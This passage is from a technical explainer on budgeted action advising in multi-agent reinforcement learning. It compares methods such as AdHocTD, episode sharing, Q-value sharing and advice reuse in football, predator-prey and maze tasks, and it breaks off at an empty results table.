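| 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
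| 100 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The formulas make advice most likely when experience is unequal. Suppose the robots use AdHocTD, and B and C each have a gap of 0.1 in some state. If all three robots have visited that state four times, the probability that A asks and receives at least one answer is 0.14. If A has visited it once and B and C have each visited it 100 times, the probability is 0.56.

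But neither formula compares the two robots' experience directly, so B can advise A about a state that A knows better. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* prevents this by not letting an agent answer if it has visited the state less often than the asker. Its agents also ask and answer less often as their budgets shrink. They multiply the probability of each by the square root of the share of the budget left, so both probabilities are halved when a quarter is left. Da Silva and colleagues' robots behave the same way with one unit left as with 1,000, which was also the weakness of a fixed threshold in the three-state problem.

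Visit counts are also a rough measure of knowledge. A robot may have visited a state a hundred times and chosen a poor action nearly every time. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge this but wanted a measure that was simple to compute.

### What happened over 5,000 attempts

The robots trained for 5,000 episodes with the variant of Sarsa that also updates recently visited states. Every 20 episodes, da Silva and colleagues switched off learning, random exploration and advice, and tested the team for 100 episodes. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times for each method. Each robot had an ask budget and a give budget of 1,000, enough to guide it through every step of about ten successful attempts.

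They compared both versions of their method with learning without advice and with two older methods. One was Torrey and Taylor's importance advising, in which each robot permanently taught one teammate. The other was episode sharing, which Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, had tested on hunters chasing prey around a grid. A hunter that caught its prey sent the whole successful episode to the other hunter, which replayed it and updated its own policy. The hunters learned faster this way than separately, though they ended up no better, and they learned faster still from an expert's episodes. Tan set no limit on communication, but in the football version each shared step of an episode used one unit from a budget of 1,000.

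The table compares each method with learning without advice, by the percentage of test episodes that ended in a goal.

| Method | Significantly worse | Significantly better | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance advising | Episodes 100–750 | None | Ran out in the same period |
| Episode sharing | None reported | Episodes 600–800 | Ran out after 80 episodes |
| AdHocVisit | None reported | Episodes 1,400–1,900 and after 4,000 | Some left at the end |
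| AdHocTD | None reported | Episode 1,400 to the end | Less than 40% used |

These periods come from about 250 tests per method, each at the 5% level. If a method performed the same as learning alone, about a dozen tests would still come out significant, probably in clusters, since neighbouring tests measure nearly the same policies. Episode sharing's lead covers only ten tests, so it is weak evidence. AdHocTD's lead covers about 180 tests in a row, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

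The improvement was modest. In an earlier two-page paper, da Silva and colleagues reported that a similar visit-based method improved final performance by roughly 6%. In the longer study, robots using AdHocVisit or AdHocTD scored about three steps sooner than robots without advice from about episode 3,000 on.

*Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes an independent test of AdHocTD. Simulated factories had to decide whether to keep incoming items or pass them on. In a hard version with three factories and six types of item, performance levelled off after about 600 rounds with AdHocTD and 900 without advice. In an easy version with two types of item, both levelled off after about 200 rounds, so advice seems to help more when there is more to learn.

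Importance advising probably failed because the teachers were beginners. They needed a Q-value gap of only 0.01 to give advice. With a learning rate of 0.1 and Q-values starting at zero, losing the ball once can create a gap of 0.1, so a robot can start advising after a single bad attempt. An AdHocTD adviser with a gap of 0.1 and one visit to the state would answer only 9% of the time. Da Silva and colleagues report results for only one threshold, so importance advising might have done better with a higher one.

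Early in training, all the teams took long shots as soon as they got the ball. These rarely went in, but when they did, the goal came quickly. After about 700 episodes, the robots found a slower and safer way to score. Until roughly episode 800, robots with importance advising took less time to score than robots without advice, but for most of that period they scored less often, so they may have been encouraging each other to keep taking long shots.

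Episode sharing may have suffered from the same habit. The robots used up their budget in the first 80 episodes, when most goals would have come from lucky long shots. They also shared only successful episodes, so teammates learned about the shots that went in but not the many that missed. A larger budget, or a rule that saved it for later episodes, might have worked much better.

AdHocTD's robots used less than 40% of their budget on average, so the cap of 1,000 had little or no effect on them. The probability formulas did nearly all the limiting. The experiment shows that robots can learn well with a few hundred pieces of advice each, but it did not test how they would cope if the cap forced them to choose between useful requests.

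AdHocTD may also have saved budget in states where advice was pointless. A robot without the ball has only one possible action, so the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is zero and no AdHocTD adviser will answer. AdHocVisit uses only visit counts, so the published algorithm allows its advisers to use up their budgets on these states.

### Announcing the action, and adding an expert

In one variation, the asker included its intended action in the request, so that teammates could give advice only when they disagreed. This applies mistake-correcting to a team, except that robots using the ad hoc methods announce an action only when they ask for advice. With this change, AdHocVisit and AdHocTD performed as well as before with less advice.

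The same change made importance advising worse. The budget lasted longer, but the teachers used it to give more misleading advice. After 2,700 episodes, these robots did significantly worse than robots that used importance advising without announcing their actions, and they finished at a lower level.

In another variation, one of the three robots had already trained for 3,000 learning steps. Da Silva and colleagues expected the older methods to benefit most from this. Every team improved, including the one without advice, since a skilled teammate helps the others learn even without sending messages. The table again compares each method with learning without advice, but here every team includes the expert.

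| Method | Significantly worse | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Importance advising | Episodes 120–650 | None |
| Episode sharing | None reported | Episodes 350–550, 2,600–3,000 and 4,950–5,000 |
| AdHocVisit | Episodes 100–400 | After 1,750 |
| AdHocTD | None | After about 1,300 |

Episode sharing benefited from the expert, whose successes were presumably better examples than lucky long shots, and it was ahead of AdHocVisit until episode 800. But AdHocTD was never significantly worse than episode sharing and was always better after episode 2,700. Importance advising still did badly, because the two beginners kept giving misleading advice alongside the expert's good advice.

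AdHocVisit's early setback shows the danger of measuring confidence by visits alone. A beginner that has visited a state 16 times will answer 80% of requests for advice there, even if it has learned nothing useful about that state. AdHocTD's advisers also need a gap between their Q-values before they answer, which was enough to avoid the setback in this experiment.

### Messages that no budget counts

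A robot can send far more messages than are counted against its ask budget. Suppose A makes ten requests. Nobody answers six of them, one teammate answers three, and both teammates answer the last one. A has used four units of its ask budget, and B and C have together used five units of their give budgets. The team has sent fifteen messages, made up of A's ten broadcast requests and the five answers.

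The give budgets may run out first. Three robots with 1,000 units each can send 3,000 answers in total. If both teammates answer every request, those answers cover only 1,500 requests, half the number that the ask budgets allow.

If B and C then have no give budget left, A receives no answers, but it can't tell whether its teammates have run out or are just unsure. A's ask budget stays the same, so it keeps using the channel to broadcast requests that nobody can answer.

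Only the formula for asking eventually makes A ask less often. If training went on forever, A would ask about each state about 12.7 times on average, which is the sum of the asking probabilities over every visit to that state. The total number of requests therefore depends on the number of states. In a game with 1,000 frequently visited states, each robot could broadcast nearly 12,700 requests without exceeding an ask budget of 1,000, if its teammates answered fewer than 1,000 of them. The rule against asking twice in an episode would reduce this number somewhat.

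Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that unanswered requests waste communication, but they don't report how many there were, and their figure of less than 40% leaves them out. Episode sharing involves no requests, so all of its communication counts against its budget. The experiment is good evidence that AdHocTD makes better use of advice, but it can't show which method sends less data.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest that robots could check how experienced their teammates are and stop asking for a while if everyone is a beginner. *Differential Advising* instead counts each request against a budget. It also describes an earlier method in which the asker contacts each neighbour with a probability based on distance, so that fewer agents receive each request. For teams of language-model agents, *Ask on Demand* (2026) uses a learned gate to approve or deny each request before it is sent, and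 its evaluation counts the total cost of running the agents.

### What the robots need to have in common

B advises A to do whatever B would do in A's position. This makes sense only if the robots have the same objective, so da Silva and colleagues assume either a shared team reward or the same rewards in the same circumstances. If B earned rewards for assists and A for goals, B might tell A to pass when A should shoot.

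B also has to translate A's state into its own terms. This is easy in the football game because the six numbers describe the field from each robot's own point of view, so B can treat A's numbers as its own. If B can see the whole field, it can work out A's numbers without a message. Otherwise, A has to include them in its request, so each unanswered request wastes more communication.

Even a perfect translation can lead to bad advice when robots have divided up the work. In the landmark task, suppose B has learned to go south because A usually goes north. When A asks for advice, B recommends what it would do in A's position, which is to go south, so both robots may head for the same landmark. The football game largely avoids this problem because only the robot with the ball has a choice to make.

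Advising is harder still when the robots have different bodies, because a shot that is sensible for a robot with a powerful kick may be hopeless for a teammate with a weaker one. The survey *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) lists differences in sensors, movement and internal representation among the problems that researchers have only partly solved or neglected.

Finally, the method relies on advisers being honest. In *Methods and Algorithms for Knowledge Reuse in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a later summary of this research, da Silva and Costa argue that bad advice shouldn't prevent most learning algorithms from converging, because advice only guides exploration and eventually stops. This gives some reassurance about honest mistakes, although agents that learn together often have no guarantee of convergence even without bad advice. Da Silva and Costa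 leave open how agents could protect themselves from malicious messages.

A's ask budget protects A from a malicious B better than B's give budget does. B keeps track of its own give budget, so a malicious B can ignore it. A controls its ask budget, and once A has received advice 1,000 times, it stops asking and no longer acts on anything B sends.

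## Predators that share values instead of actions, and ways to reuse advice

A piece of action advice has little lasting effect. If robot B tells robot A to go left, A goes left once, adjusts one Q-value slightly, and has to ask again next time if it is still unsure. When the number of messages is fixed, a team can get more from each one by putting more information into it, using it more than once, or applying it to more than one state.

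### Sending the Q-value itself

*A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint* (Zhu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) presents the *partaker-sharer framework*. It keeps the football robots' two budgets and their visit-based rule for asking, but agents send more information in each message and use a different rule for when to answer.

1. A broadcasts its state, along with the number of times it has updated its Q-value for each action there.
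2. B finds its own best action in that state and multiplies its update count for that action by a discount, ξ. It answers only if the result is higher than A's count for the same action.
3. B sends the action, its Q-value and the discounted count.
4. A replaces its own Q-value for the action with B's, then takes whichever action now has the highest Q-value. If several teammates send values for the same action, A picks one at random.

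The discount depends on the gap between B's highest and lowest Q-values:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{gap}+1}$$

Suppose A has updated the Q-value for an action 3 times and B has updated it 20 times. If B's gap is 0.25, ξ is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and B's discounted count is 20 × 0.2 = 4. This is more than 3, so B shares its value. If the gap is 0.1, ξ is about 0.09 and the discounted count is about 1.8, so B does not share its value. It would need at least 34 updates to do so. B needs more experience before it can answer when its choice of action matters less.

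The new rule compares agents' experience directly, which the football robots' method did not do. It also stops a robot from advising after losing the ball just once, which importance advising allowed. If Q-values start at zero, that robot's best action is one it has never tried. Its update count for that action is zero, so it can't answer.

The rule protects A least when A has no experience, because any discounted count above zero then lets B answer, even after a single update. The rule also depends on the scale of the rewards. In Pac-Man, a gap of 400 points would make ξ about 0.998, which is almost no discount.

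### Three tests with shrinking budgets

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with learning alone, with AdHocTD, and with a hybrid, AdHocTD-Q. The hybrid decides when to ask and answer exactly as AdHocTD does, but its advisers send Q-values instead of actions. This separates the effect of the message from the effect of the rule for answering.

In the first task, four predators chase one prey around a grid. The prey moves at random 20% of the time and otherwise runs away. The predators catch it only by standing on all four sides at once, and each then receives a reward of 1. The second task is the football game from the previous section. The third, Spread, is a small version of the landmark task, with two agents and two landmarks on a six-by-six grid.

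| | Predator-prey | Football | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training episodes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Runs | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ask and give budgets, each | Unlimited, 2,500, 1,800 | Unlimited, 150, 50 | Unlimited, 3,000, 1,500 |
| Values each agent shared when the cap did not bind | About 2,000 | 125 | About 2,500 |

The last two rows show that the middle budget restricted only the older rules. The partaker-sharer agents always needed less than that budget allowed, and they ran short only at the smallest one.

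With unlimited budgets, both ways of sharing values beat action advice in all three tasks. In predator-prey and football, AdHocTD-Q eventually did about as well as the partaker-sharer method, but it sent many more values to do so. In football, AdHocTD-Q was slightly ahead between episodes 4,000 and 6,000.

The methods performed differently at the middle budgets. In predator-prey, AdHocTD-Q used up its 2,500 messages by about episode 2,000, and AdHocTD by about episode 6,000. In football, both used up their budgets of 150 before episode 2,000, and then scored significantly less often than the partaker-sharer team. In Spread, with a budget of 3,000, AdHocTD did no better than learning alone, and AdHocTD-Q did only slightly better.

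At the smallest budgets, all the methods ran short of messages, but the partaker-sharer method still came first in every task, though its performance in Spread fell when the budget was cut to 1,500. AdHocTD and AdHocTD-Q did significantly worse than agents that never communicated. They had probably used up their budgets while all the agents were still beginners, leaving none for better advice later.

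AdHocTD-Q failed in Spread even though it also sent values. Values carry more information than actions, but they didn't help when the wrong agents sent them at the wrong time. Much of the advantage under tight budgets must therefore come from the rule for answering, which Zhu and colleagues didn't test with action advice.

The older rules might also have performed better with different settings. In predator-prey, Zhu and colleagues tuned the constants for asking and answering with an unlimited budget, then kept the same constants when they capped it. Agents tuned to ask less often would have made a small budget last longer.

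### Why one value can replace several actions

To see how sharing values affected learning, Zhu and colleagues examined one run of a simpler game with two predators. In one state, predator 2 kept advising predator 1 to go up, but predator 1's Q-value for going up started to climb steadily only after seven pieces of advice. When the predators shared values instead, a single message immediately made "up" the highest-rated action.

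The difference comes from the update rule. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven visits move an estimate only 52% (1 − 0.9⁷) of the way to a fixed target. A shared value moves it all the way in one step, and predator 1 keeps the benefit after its budget runs out.

By the same arithmetic, if B sends a value that is too high, A needs about seven further tries of that action to halve the error. If the value is too low, A may stop choosing the action and never correct the error. When B shares values, A changes its Q-values before testing them against a real reward, whereas with action advice it tries the suggested action and receives a reward first.

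In a second state, predator 2's early values favoured the wrong action, but predator 1 recovered after receiving four values in all. Zhu and colleagues expect recovery to be slower when rewards are random or Q-values change drastically during learning. They chose both states from a single run, so the examples show how sharing values can help but not how often it does.

### What the larger messages cost

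The budgets count a shared value and a recommended action as one message each, but a value takes more bits. In the earlier landmark example, a request with two answers took 48 bits. Under the partaker-sharer rule, A also sends five update counts, and each answer includes a Q-value and a discounted count. With 32 bits for each of these numbers, the exchange takes 336 bits.

That is seven times as many, so on a channel that limits total bits, replacing seven exchanges with one would save nothing. The RoboCup rules count messages instead, and each of these messages would fit easily within 128 bytes, so the extra content would not count against the limit. Rounding the numbers to fewer bits would reduce the difference.

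Unanswered requests still don't count against the budget, and each request is now longer. In Spread, the constant for asking was 1, so an agent would ask about each frequently visited state 4.8 times on average, or about 5,900 times across roughly 1,230 states. Each agent shared about 2,500 values, so more than half of its teammate's requests probably went unanswered. Zhu and colleagues report how many values the agents gave but not how many requests went unanswered.

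Sharing values also requires the agents to be interchangeable. Action advice requires only that the agents share a list of actions, but Q-values are useful only if both agents expect the same future reward from the same action in the same state. Robots that have divided up the landmarks could therefore mislead each other with values as easily as with advice.

Finally, A must be able to change one Q-value without affecting the others. This is easy in a table, but a neural network stores all its estimates in shared weights, so changing one can change others. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the received value as a target in an ordinary learning update instead. A's estimate would then move only part of the way towards that value, losing some of the advantage of receiving it.

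### Sharing warnings as well as advice

*Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* sends different information in the message and does not change the asker's Q-values. The adviser sends its best and worst actions, the probability it gives to each, and a score for its experience and certainty. It answers if it has visited the state more often than the asker, or if its highest Q-value for that state is greater than the asker's.

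The asker moves its own action probabilities part of the way towards the adviser's. Suppose the asker, A, would go left with probability 0.20, while the adviser, B, considers left its worst action and would choose it with probability 0.02. If A gives B's warning full weight and moves halfway, its probability of going left falls to 0.11 before it rescales all its action probabilities to add up to 1. A then either takes its best action or explores after ruling out some of the worst actions.

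Agents begin sharing at episode 5,000, when warnings have all the weight and recommendations have none, on the assumption that agents early in training have learned more about what fails than about what works. In the main experiment, the weight of a warning at episode x was 5,000/x, so it fell to a half by episode 10,000 and a tenth by episode 50,000.

That experiment used a mining game designed to trap learners in a poor habit. Miners could collect stones worth 0.3 points each at every step. They could also spend ten steps at a gold mine, losing 1 point per step, to earn 30. Mining gold earned much more overall, but a miner who gave up after nine steps had lost 9 points and gained nothing. AdHocTD's miners passed their preference for stones on to one another. With the new method, teams of six matched AdHocTD's performance in half as many episodes and then overtook it.

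The method worked best with both warnings and recommendations, and removing the warnings did more harm than removing the recommendations. The warnings helped even though they could have made the trap worse, since a beginner who always left the mine early would rate staying there as a bad action. The comparison of warnings and recommendations covers only the six-miner game, so it doesn't show that warnings are more useful in general. The paper acknowledges that following advice exactly may be faster when the best strategy is obvious.

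The agents used 30.1% of AdHocTD's ask budget with six miners, 33.5% with three, and 8% in another game where agents cleaned a river so that apples would grow. Part of this reduction may come from how the method counts requests. In its published algorithm, a request counts against the ask budget only if the answer changes the asker's action probabilities, even though the adviser has already sent the message. AdHocTD counts every answered request. Each agent could receive help 50,000 times, and the give budgets were too large to run out, so the tests don't show how the method would perform if budgets were tight.

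### Using the same advice again

A simpler way to get more from a message is to remember it. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) had agents store each piece of action advice with the state it was given for, and tested three rules for deciding when to reuse it.

- **Q-change** keeps reusing the advice as long as the Q-value of the advised action rises by more than a set amount each time.
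- **Reusing budget** allows a fixed number of uses, L, for each piece of advice.
- **Decay** reuses the advice with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor ρ with each use. With ρ at 0.9, the probability is 0.35 after ten uses.

Under all three rules, new advice for a state replaces the old advice. Zhu and colleagues added the rules to AdHocTD and tested them in three games. In Mario, one student learned from a trained teacher with a budget of 50,000, over 30 runs. In predator-prey, all four predators were learners with budgets of 4,000, over 400 runs. In football, the robots had budgets of 600, over 50 runs. The table shows averages over all of training, using the best of three settings for each reuse rule.

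| Method | Mario: reward | Predator-prey: steps to catch | Football: goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,286 | 388 | 59.9 |
| Advice used once | 1,239 | 371 | 61.9 |
| Q-change | 1,362 | 449 | 62.3 |
| Reusing budget | 1,538 | 325 | 63.6 |
| Decay | 1,520 | 313 | 64.0 |
| Decay, slowest setting | 1,418 | 365 | 56.2 |

In Mario, students that used each piece of advice only once did worse than students with no advice, even though the teacher was fully trained. Reusing the same kind of advice greatly improved performance, and students with the fixed or decaying rule also used less of their budget. The rule based on Q-values was less reliable. In predator-prey, teams using it learned more slowly than agents learning alone, perhaps because a single change in a Q-value is a noisy sign of whether advice was good.

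The last row shows that holding on to advice for too long can hurt performance. In Mario, the student with the slowest decay earned 1,722 points in its first episode, far more than any other student. It then had little chance to explore, and its average over training was lower than with faster decay. In football, where the advisers were also learning, the team with the slowest decay did worse than robots without advice.

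The best value of ρ was 0.9 in Mario, 0.99 in predator-prey and 0.8 in football, where 0.99 harmed the team's performance. A designer has to train several teams to find the right setting, as with the threshold for a Pac-Man teacher.

The published rules also stop agents from reusing stored advice as soon as their ask budget runs out, when they can no longer ask for new advice to replace it. A rule that let agents keep reusing advice after that point might get more from a small budget, though advice from beginners would still need to expire after a while.

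### Borrowing advice from a neighbouring state

Stored advice helps only if the learner returns to the same state. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* relaxes this requirement. Two states count as neighbours if the differences between their features add up to no more than 1. For example, a search robot may see the eight squares around it, each either empty or blocked. Each of the 256 possible patterns has eight neighbours that differ in a single square, so an adviser that knows one pattern can give advice on nine.

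The robot first checks whether it has visited a neighbouring state. If it has, it uses its own Q-values from that state, which takes nothing from its communication budget. Otherwise it broadcasts a request, and a teammate may send the Q-values of every action in the requested state or a neighbouring one. The robot uses these to adjust its action probabilities without overwriting its own Q-values.

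The paper borrows its method for handling neighbours from *differential privacy*, a technique that adds random noise to the answers from a database so that no single record makes a noticeable difference. The robot adds noise to Q-values from a neighbouring state. In the search task, a target was worth 10 points and the noise averaged 3 points in size.

It's hard to see why adding noise should improve the advice, since the noise is as likely to raise a Q-value as to lower it. The paper's proof that noise increases the average reward works only for probabilities below one half, which is no better than chance. The experiments don't include a version without noise, so they can't show whether the noise helps.

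The assumption that neighbouring states call for the same action can also fail badly. For example, "go up" may be right when the square above the robot is empty but wrong in a neighbouring state where that square is blocked. The paper suggests giving some features more weight than others in future versions. A robot could then ignore small differences in one feature but decline to reuse advice when another feature differs.

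In larger grids with fixed targets, robots using the method needed up to 20% fewer steps than robots without advice and up to 10% fewer than robots using AdHocTD. These results don't match the paper's closing summary, which gives larger reductions of 40% and 15–20% for all versions of the task. In the hard factory task described earlier, performance levelled off after about 500 rounds, 100 sooner than with AdHocTD.

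Borrowing from neighbours may explain only part of these gains, because there were three other changes at the same time. The agents sent full sets of Q-values, asked less often as their budgets shrank, and used one budget for both asking and answering.

A single budget makes it easier for agents to specialise. Suppose B learns quickly and no longer needs help. With separate budgets of 100 for asking and 100 for answering, B must stop after 100 answers, whereas with one budget of 200 it can use all its remaining messages for teaching. But if B makes 150 requests early on and nobody answers, it will have only 50 messages left when it has something to teach.

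The method reduces this risk by letting an agent ask about a state only after visiting it a set number of times. The drawback is that the agent gets no outside help on its first visits, when AdHocTD's agents are most likely to ask. The paper doesn't report the size of the budget in its experiments, so the results don't show whether a single budget works better than two.

### Recognising similar situations

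In other research, learners keep advice for the long term and learn which states are similar enough to share it. In *persistent advising*, a learner stores a trainer's advice and reuses it with a probability that falls over time. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that learners that kept advice needed significantly fewer interactions than those that discarded it, as long as the advice was accurate enough.

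Trainers could reduce the number further by giving general rules instead of advice for single states. But a rule may take more time and thought to write, and the study didn't measure this. A cap on messages could therefore save less of the trainer's attention than it appears to.

In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021), the learner generalises the advice. It sorts states into clusters and stores one piece of advice for each, so a recommendation for one state applies to every state in its cluster. In tests on balancing a pole and steering a simulated household robot, learners did better with this method than without it, with the trainer interacting equally often in both cases.

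The clusters can be very broad. The household robot's states were colour images with more than 12,000 numbers each, yet the method sorted them all into four groups. The robot might then reuse advice to turn left in one corner across a quarter of the house.

In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) replaced the clusters with an *encoder*, a neural network that turns the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. They trained it to predict a teacher's actions, so situations where the teacher acts similarly get similar lists. The learner stores each piece of advice with the list for its situation. When no new advice is available, it combines the actions from up to five close matches by majority vote or averaging. It uses the result only if the stored actions agree closely enough.

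Liang and Cruz tested this on four tasks with nine random seeds each. A teacher gave correct advice at half the time steps, so there was no fixed cap on the number of messages. The table shows how many times the learner reused stored advice. The encoder figures are for one of the two network designs they tried.

| Task | Exact same state | Clusters | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, two possible moves | 18 | 6,032 | 28,025 |
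| Balancing a pole, adjustable force | 1 | 5,892 | 16,553 |
| Four-legged robot | 0 | 141,952 | 119,721 |
| Four-legged robot with hidden speed | 0 | 73,990 | 63,288 |

Remembering exact states is almost useless when positions and speeds vary continuously, because the learner hardly ever returns to the same state. The encoder led to the fastest early learning, including on the four-legged robot, where clustering reused advice more often. Clustering used only two clusters there, so much of that reuse was probably inappropriate. How often a learner reuses advice is therefore a poor measure of how much it gains.

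The early advantage did not always last. When the learner had to choose an exact force, averaging old advice sometimes lowered its rewards later in training. A looser standard for similarity made early learning on the four-legged robot faster still, but then prevented the learner from settling on a good policy. Liang and Cruz suggest making the stored advice fade sooner or combining fewer memories as training progresses. The method was also sensitive to mistakes in the advice, because it matches situations by similarity and has no way to check whether the advice was right.

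Other learners generalise by imitating their advisers. The method in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains a second network on past advice and uses it only in states where its predictions are consistent. In three Atari games, this significantly improved learning even when the student used up its budget as early as possible. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) combines this kind of reuse with a rule for when to ask.

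The second network learns only from advice already counted in the student's budget. Liang and Cruz's encoder needs a separate recording of the teacher's states and actions before the student starts, which no message budget includes. They acknowledge that this extra information may explain part of the improvement. A student with such a recording could also learn to copy the teacher directly, without asking for advice. Teams that start from scratch have no such recording, because none of their members has a finished policy to record.

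## Neural-network learners that cannot count their visits

The football robots decided when to ask and when to answer by counting their visits to each state. Counting works only if states recur. In the landmark task, where the landmarks start in new places each episode, three robots and three landmarks can be arranged on the grid in roughly a trillion ways. A million steps of training would cover at most a millionth of these arrangements, so nearly every state would have a count of zero. Under AdHocVisit's formulas, a robot always asks about a state it has never visited, and a teammate that has visited that state at most once never answers. The robots would therefore broadcast a request at almost every step and get almost no replies.

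Counts also don't reflect a neural network's main strength, its ability to estimate Q-values for new states from their similarity to old ones. A robot that has often walked three squares north to a landmark probably knows what to do from four squares away, even if its count there is zero.

### Measuring familiarity with two extra networks

*Random network distillation* replaces the count with a prediction error. Its inventors used it to reward agents for exploring, and İlhan and colleagues used it to measure confidence. Each robot has two extra networks with the same structure but different random starting weights.

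1. The *target* network turns a state into a list of numbers. Its weights never change, so the list is arbitrary but always the same for a given state.
2. The *predictor* network receives the same state and produces its own list.
3. Whenever the robot trains its Q-value network on a batch of states, it also trains the predictor to match the target's lists for those states.
4. To judge how familiar a state is, the robot runs both networks and adds up the squared differences between their lists.

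If G is the target and Ĝ the predictor, the robot's uncertainty about state s is

$$u(s) = \lVert \hat{G}(s) - G(s) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the target gives (0.8, −0.3) for a state and the untrained predictor gives (0.1, 0.4). The uncertainty is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. After training on this state and others like it, the predictor gives (0.7, −0.2), and the uncertainty falls to 0.02. It also falls for similar states that the robot has never visited.

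The drawback is that the error has no fixed scale, whereas a visit count means the same thing in any task. An error of 5 may be high for one pair of networks and low for another, so the designer has to find suitable thresholds by trial. Like a visit count, the error measures familiarity rather than skill.

### Three robots with different pasts

İlhan and colleagues used the football robots' protocol, with separate budgets for asking and giving and a majority vote among advisers. A robot asked for advice when its uncertainty was above 10, and a teammate could answer only if its own uncertainty about the same state was below 3. The adviser's uncertainty was therefore always less than a third of the asker's, which gave some protection against advice from a less experienced teammate. The protection was approximate because each robot had its own networks.

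The advisers followed one of two rules. Under early advising, they answered whenever they were confident enough, and under importance advising, they also needed a Q-value gap of more than 1.

Identical robots that can see the whole grid tend to learn much the same things, so İlhan and colleagues gave them different pasts. They scored teams from 0 to 1, where 1 matches a team of hand-programmed experts, and built two kinds of team:

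- **Mixed skill:** one robot was untrained, one came from a team that had trained for 10,000 episodes and scored 0.45, and one came from a team that had trained for 20,000 and scored 0.91.
- **Different regions:** each robot came from a team that had trained for 10,000 episodes with the robots and landmarks confined to particular parts of the grid. These teams scored between 0.41 and 0.51 on their own kind of level.

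The mixed-skill team then trained for 10,000 episodes and the regional team for 20,000, with a test on 50 fixed levels every 100 episodes. The table shows the area under the learning curve, averaged over 10 runs. A perfect score at every test would give about 100 for the mixed-skill team and 200 for the regional team.

| Ask and give budgets, each | Mixed skill, early | Mixed skill, importance | Regions, early | Regions, importance |
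|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 68.26 | 68.26 | 105.46 | 105.46 |
| 1,000 | 68.27 | 68.92 | 110.80 | 107.60 |
| 2,000 | 67.16 | 68.16 | 108.40 | 106.47 |
| 5,000 | 67.86 | 69.49 | 112.69 | 107.32 |
| 10,000 | 67.28 | 69.60 | 112.14 | 107.04 |
| 20,000 | 68.87 | 69.01 | 112.14 | 107.32 |
| Unlimited | 68.00 | 69.01 | 112.14 | 107.32 |

Advice made little or no difference to the mixed-skill team. The best area, 69.60, was only 2% above the area without advice, and the final scores were nearly the same, at 0.88 and 0.87. İlhan and colleagues compared areas and scores at four points in training for every rule and budget, about 90 distinct comparisons in all. Only one was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the four or five expected by chance alone.

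The regional team gained more. Early advising with a budget of 5,000 raised the area by 7% and the final score from 0.86 to 0.89, and both differences are large compared with the variation between runs. Each robot in this team could both teach and learn from its teammates, whereas the untrained robot in the other team had little to teach. Importance advising helped the regional team much less. İlhan and colleagues suspect that Q-value gaps are a poor guide to importance when each robot has learned in a different part of the grid.

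They also point out that a robot's knowledge depends on the teammates it trained with. An adviser from another team may recommend a move that made sense only with its old partners. Majority voting can't correct this if both advisers have the same habit.

### Why a larger budget often changed nothing

For the regional team with early advising, the results for 10,000, 20,000 and unlimited budgets are identical at every point reported, because the robots never needed 10,000 pieces of advice. As they trained, their uncertainty fell below 10 in more and more states and they stopped asking. The thresholds limited advice more than the budgets did, as the probability formulas did in the football game.

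Importance advising needed even less. Its results are the same with budgets of 5,000 and 20,000 and with no limit. The result for 10,000 is slightly different, which is hard to explain if the budget of 5,000 never ran out.

In the mixed-skill team, early advising gave different results with a budget of 20,000 than with no limit, so some robots must have used up even the larger budget, without clear benefit. A larger budget can therefore fail to help because the robots don't use it, or because they use it on advice that teaches them nothing.

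Even the smaller budgets are hard to rank. With 1,000 pieces of advice, the regional team made about three-quarters of the gain it made with 5,000, but with 2,000 only two-fifths. There is no obvious reason why doubling the budget would hurt, so the dip is probably noise from having only 10 runs.

Advice may also take longer to affect these learners than the football robots. These networks learn from a *replay memory*, a store of past steps from which they repeatedly draw small batches. İlhan and colleagues' robots stored up to 25,000 steps and drew 64 at a time, so a step taken on advice might not change any Q-values for a while. To reduce this delay, the robots drew surprising steps more often.

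### Counting advice instead of visits

Familiarity is a poor reason to stop asking if the learner became familiar with a state before any good adviser was available. A follow-up by the same team, *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, changes when the predictor learns. It now trains only on states where the student has received advice, so the error shows how new the *advice* would be. If η is a threshold set by the designer, the student asks with probability

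$$P_{\text{ask}}(s) = \min\left(1, \frac{u(s)}{\eta}\right)$$

With η at 0.001, an error of 0.0004 gives the student a 40% chance of asking. The predictor trains on one advised state at a time, so its error gradually rises on states it hasn't trained on for a while, and the student occasionally asks about them again.

The experiments had one student and one fixed teacher. In the grid task described earlier, where a budget of 50,000 made early advising risky, the student had to cross a nine-by-nine maze of rooms and pits within 50 steps. In one version, the teacher arrived only after 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps. By then, a student that measured the novelty of states had become familiar with the maze without learning a good route, and it largely ignored the teacher. A student that measured the uncertainty in its own Q-values also largely ignored the teacher. The student that measured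 the novelty of advice learned from the late teacher with a budget of either 5,000 or 50,000.

The paper then tested the rules on simplified versions of five Atari games. The teacher was present from the start, and training lasted 1.5 million steps. The table shows how far each rule was ahead of or behind early advising, averaged over the five games.

| Rule | Final score, budget 50,000 | Final score, budget 250,000 | Area, budget 50,000 | Area, budget 250,000 |
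|---|---|---|---|---|
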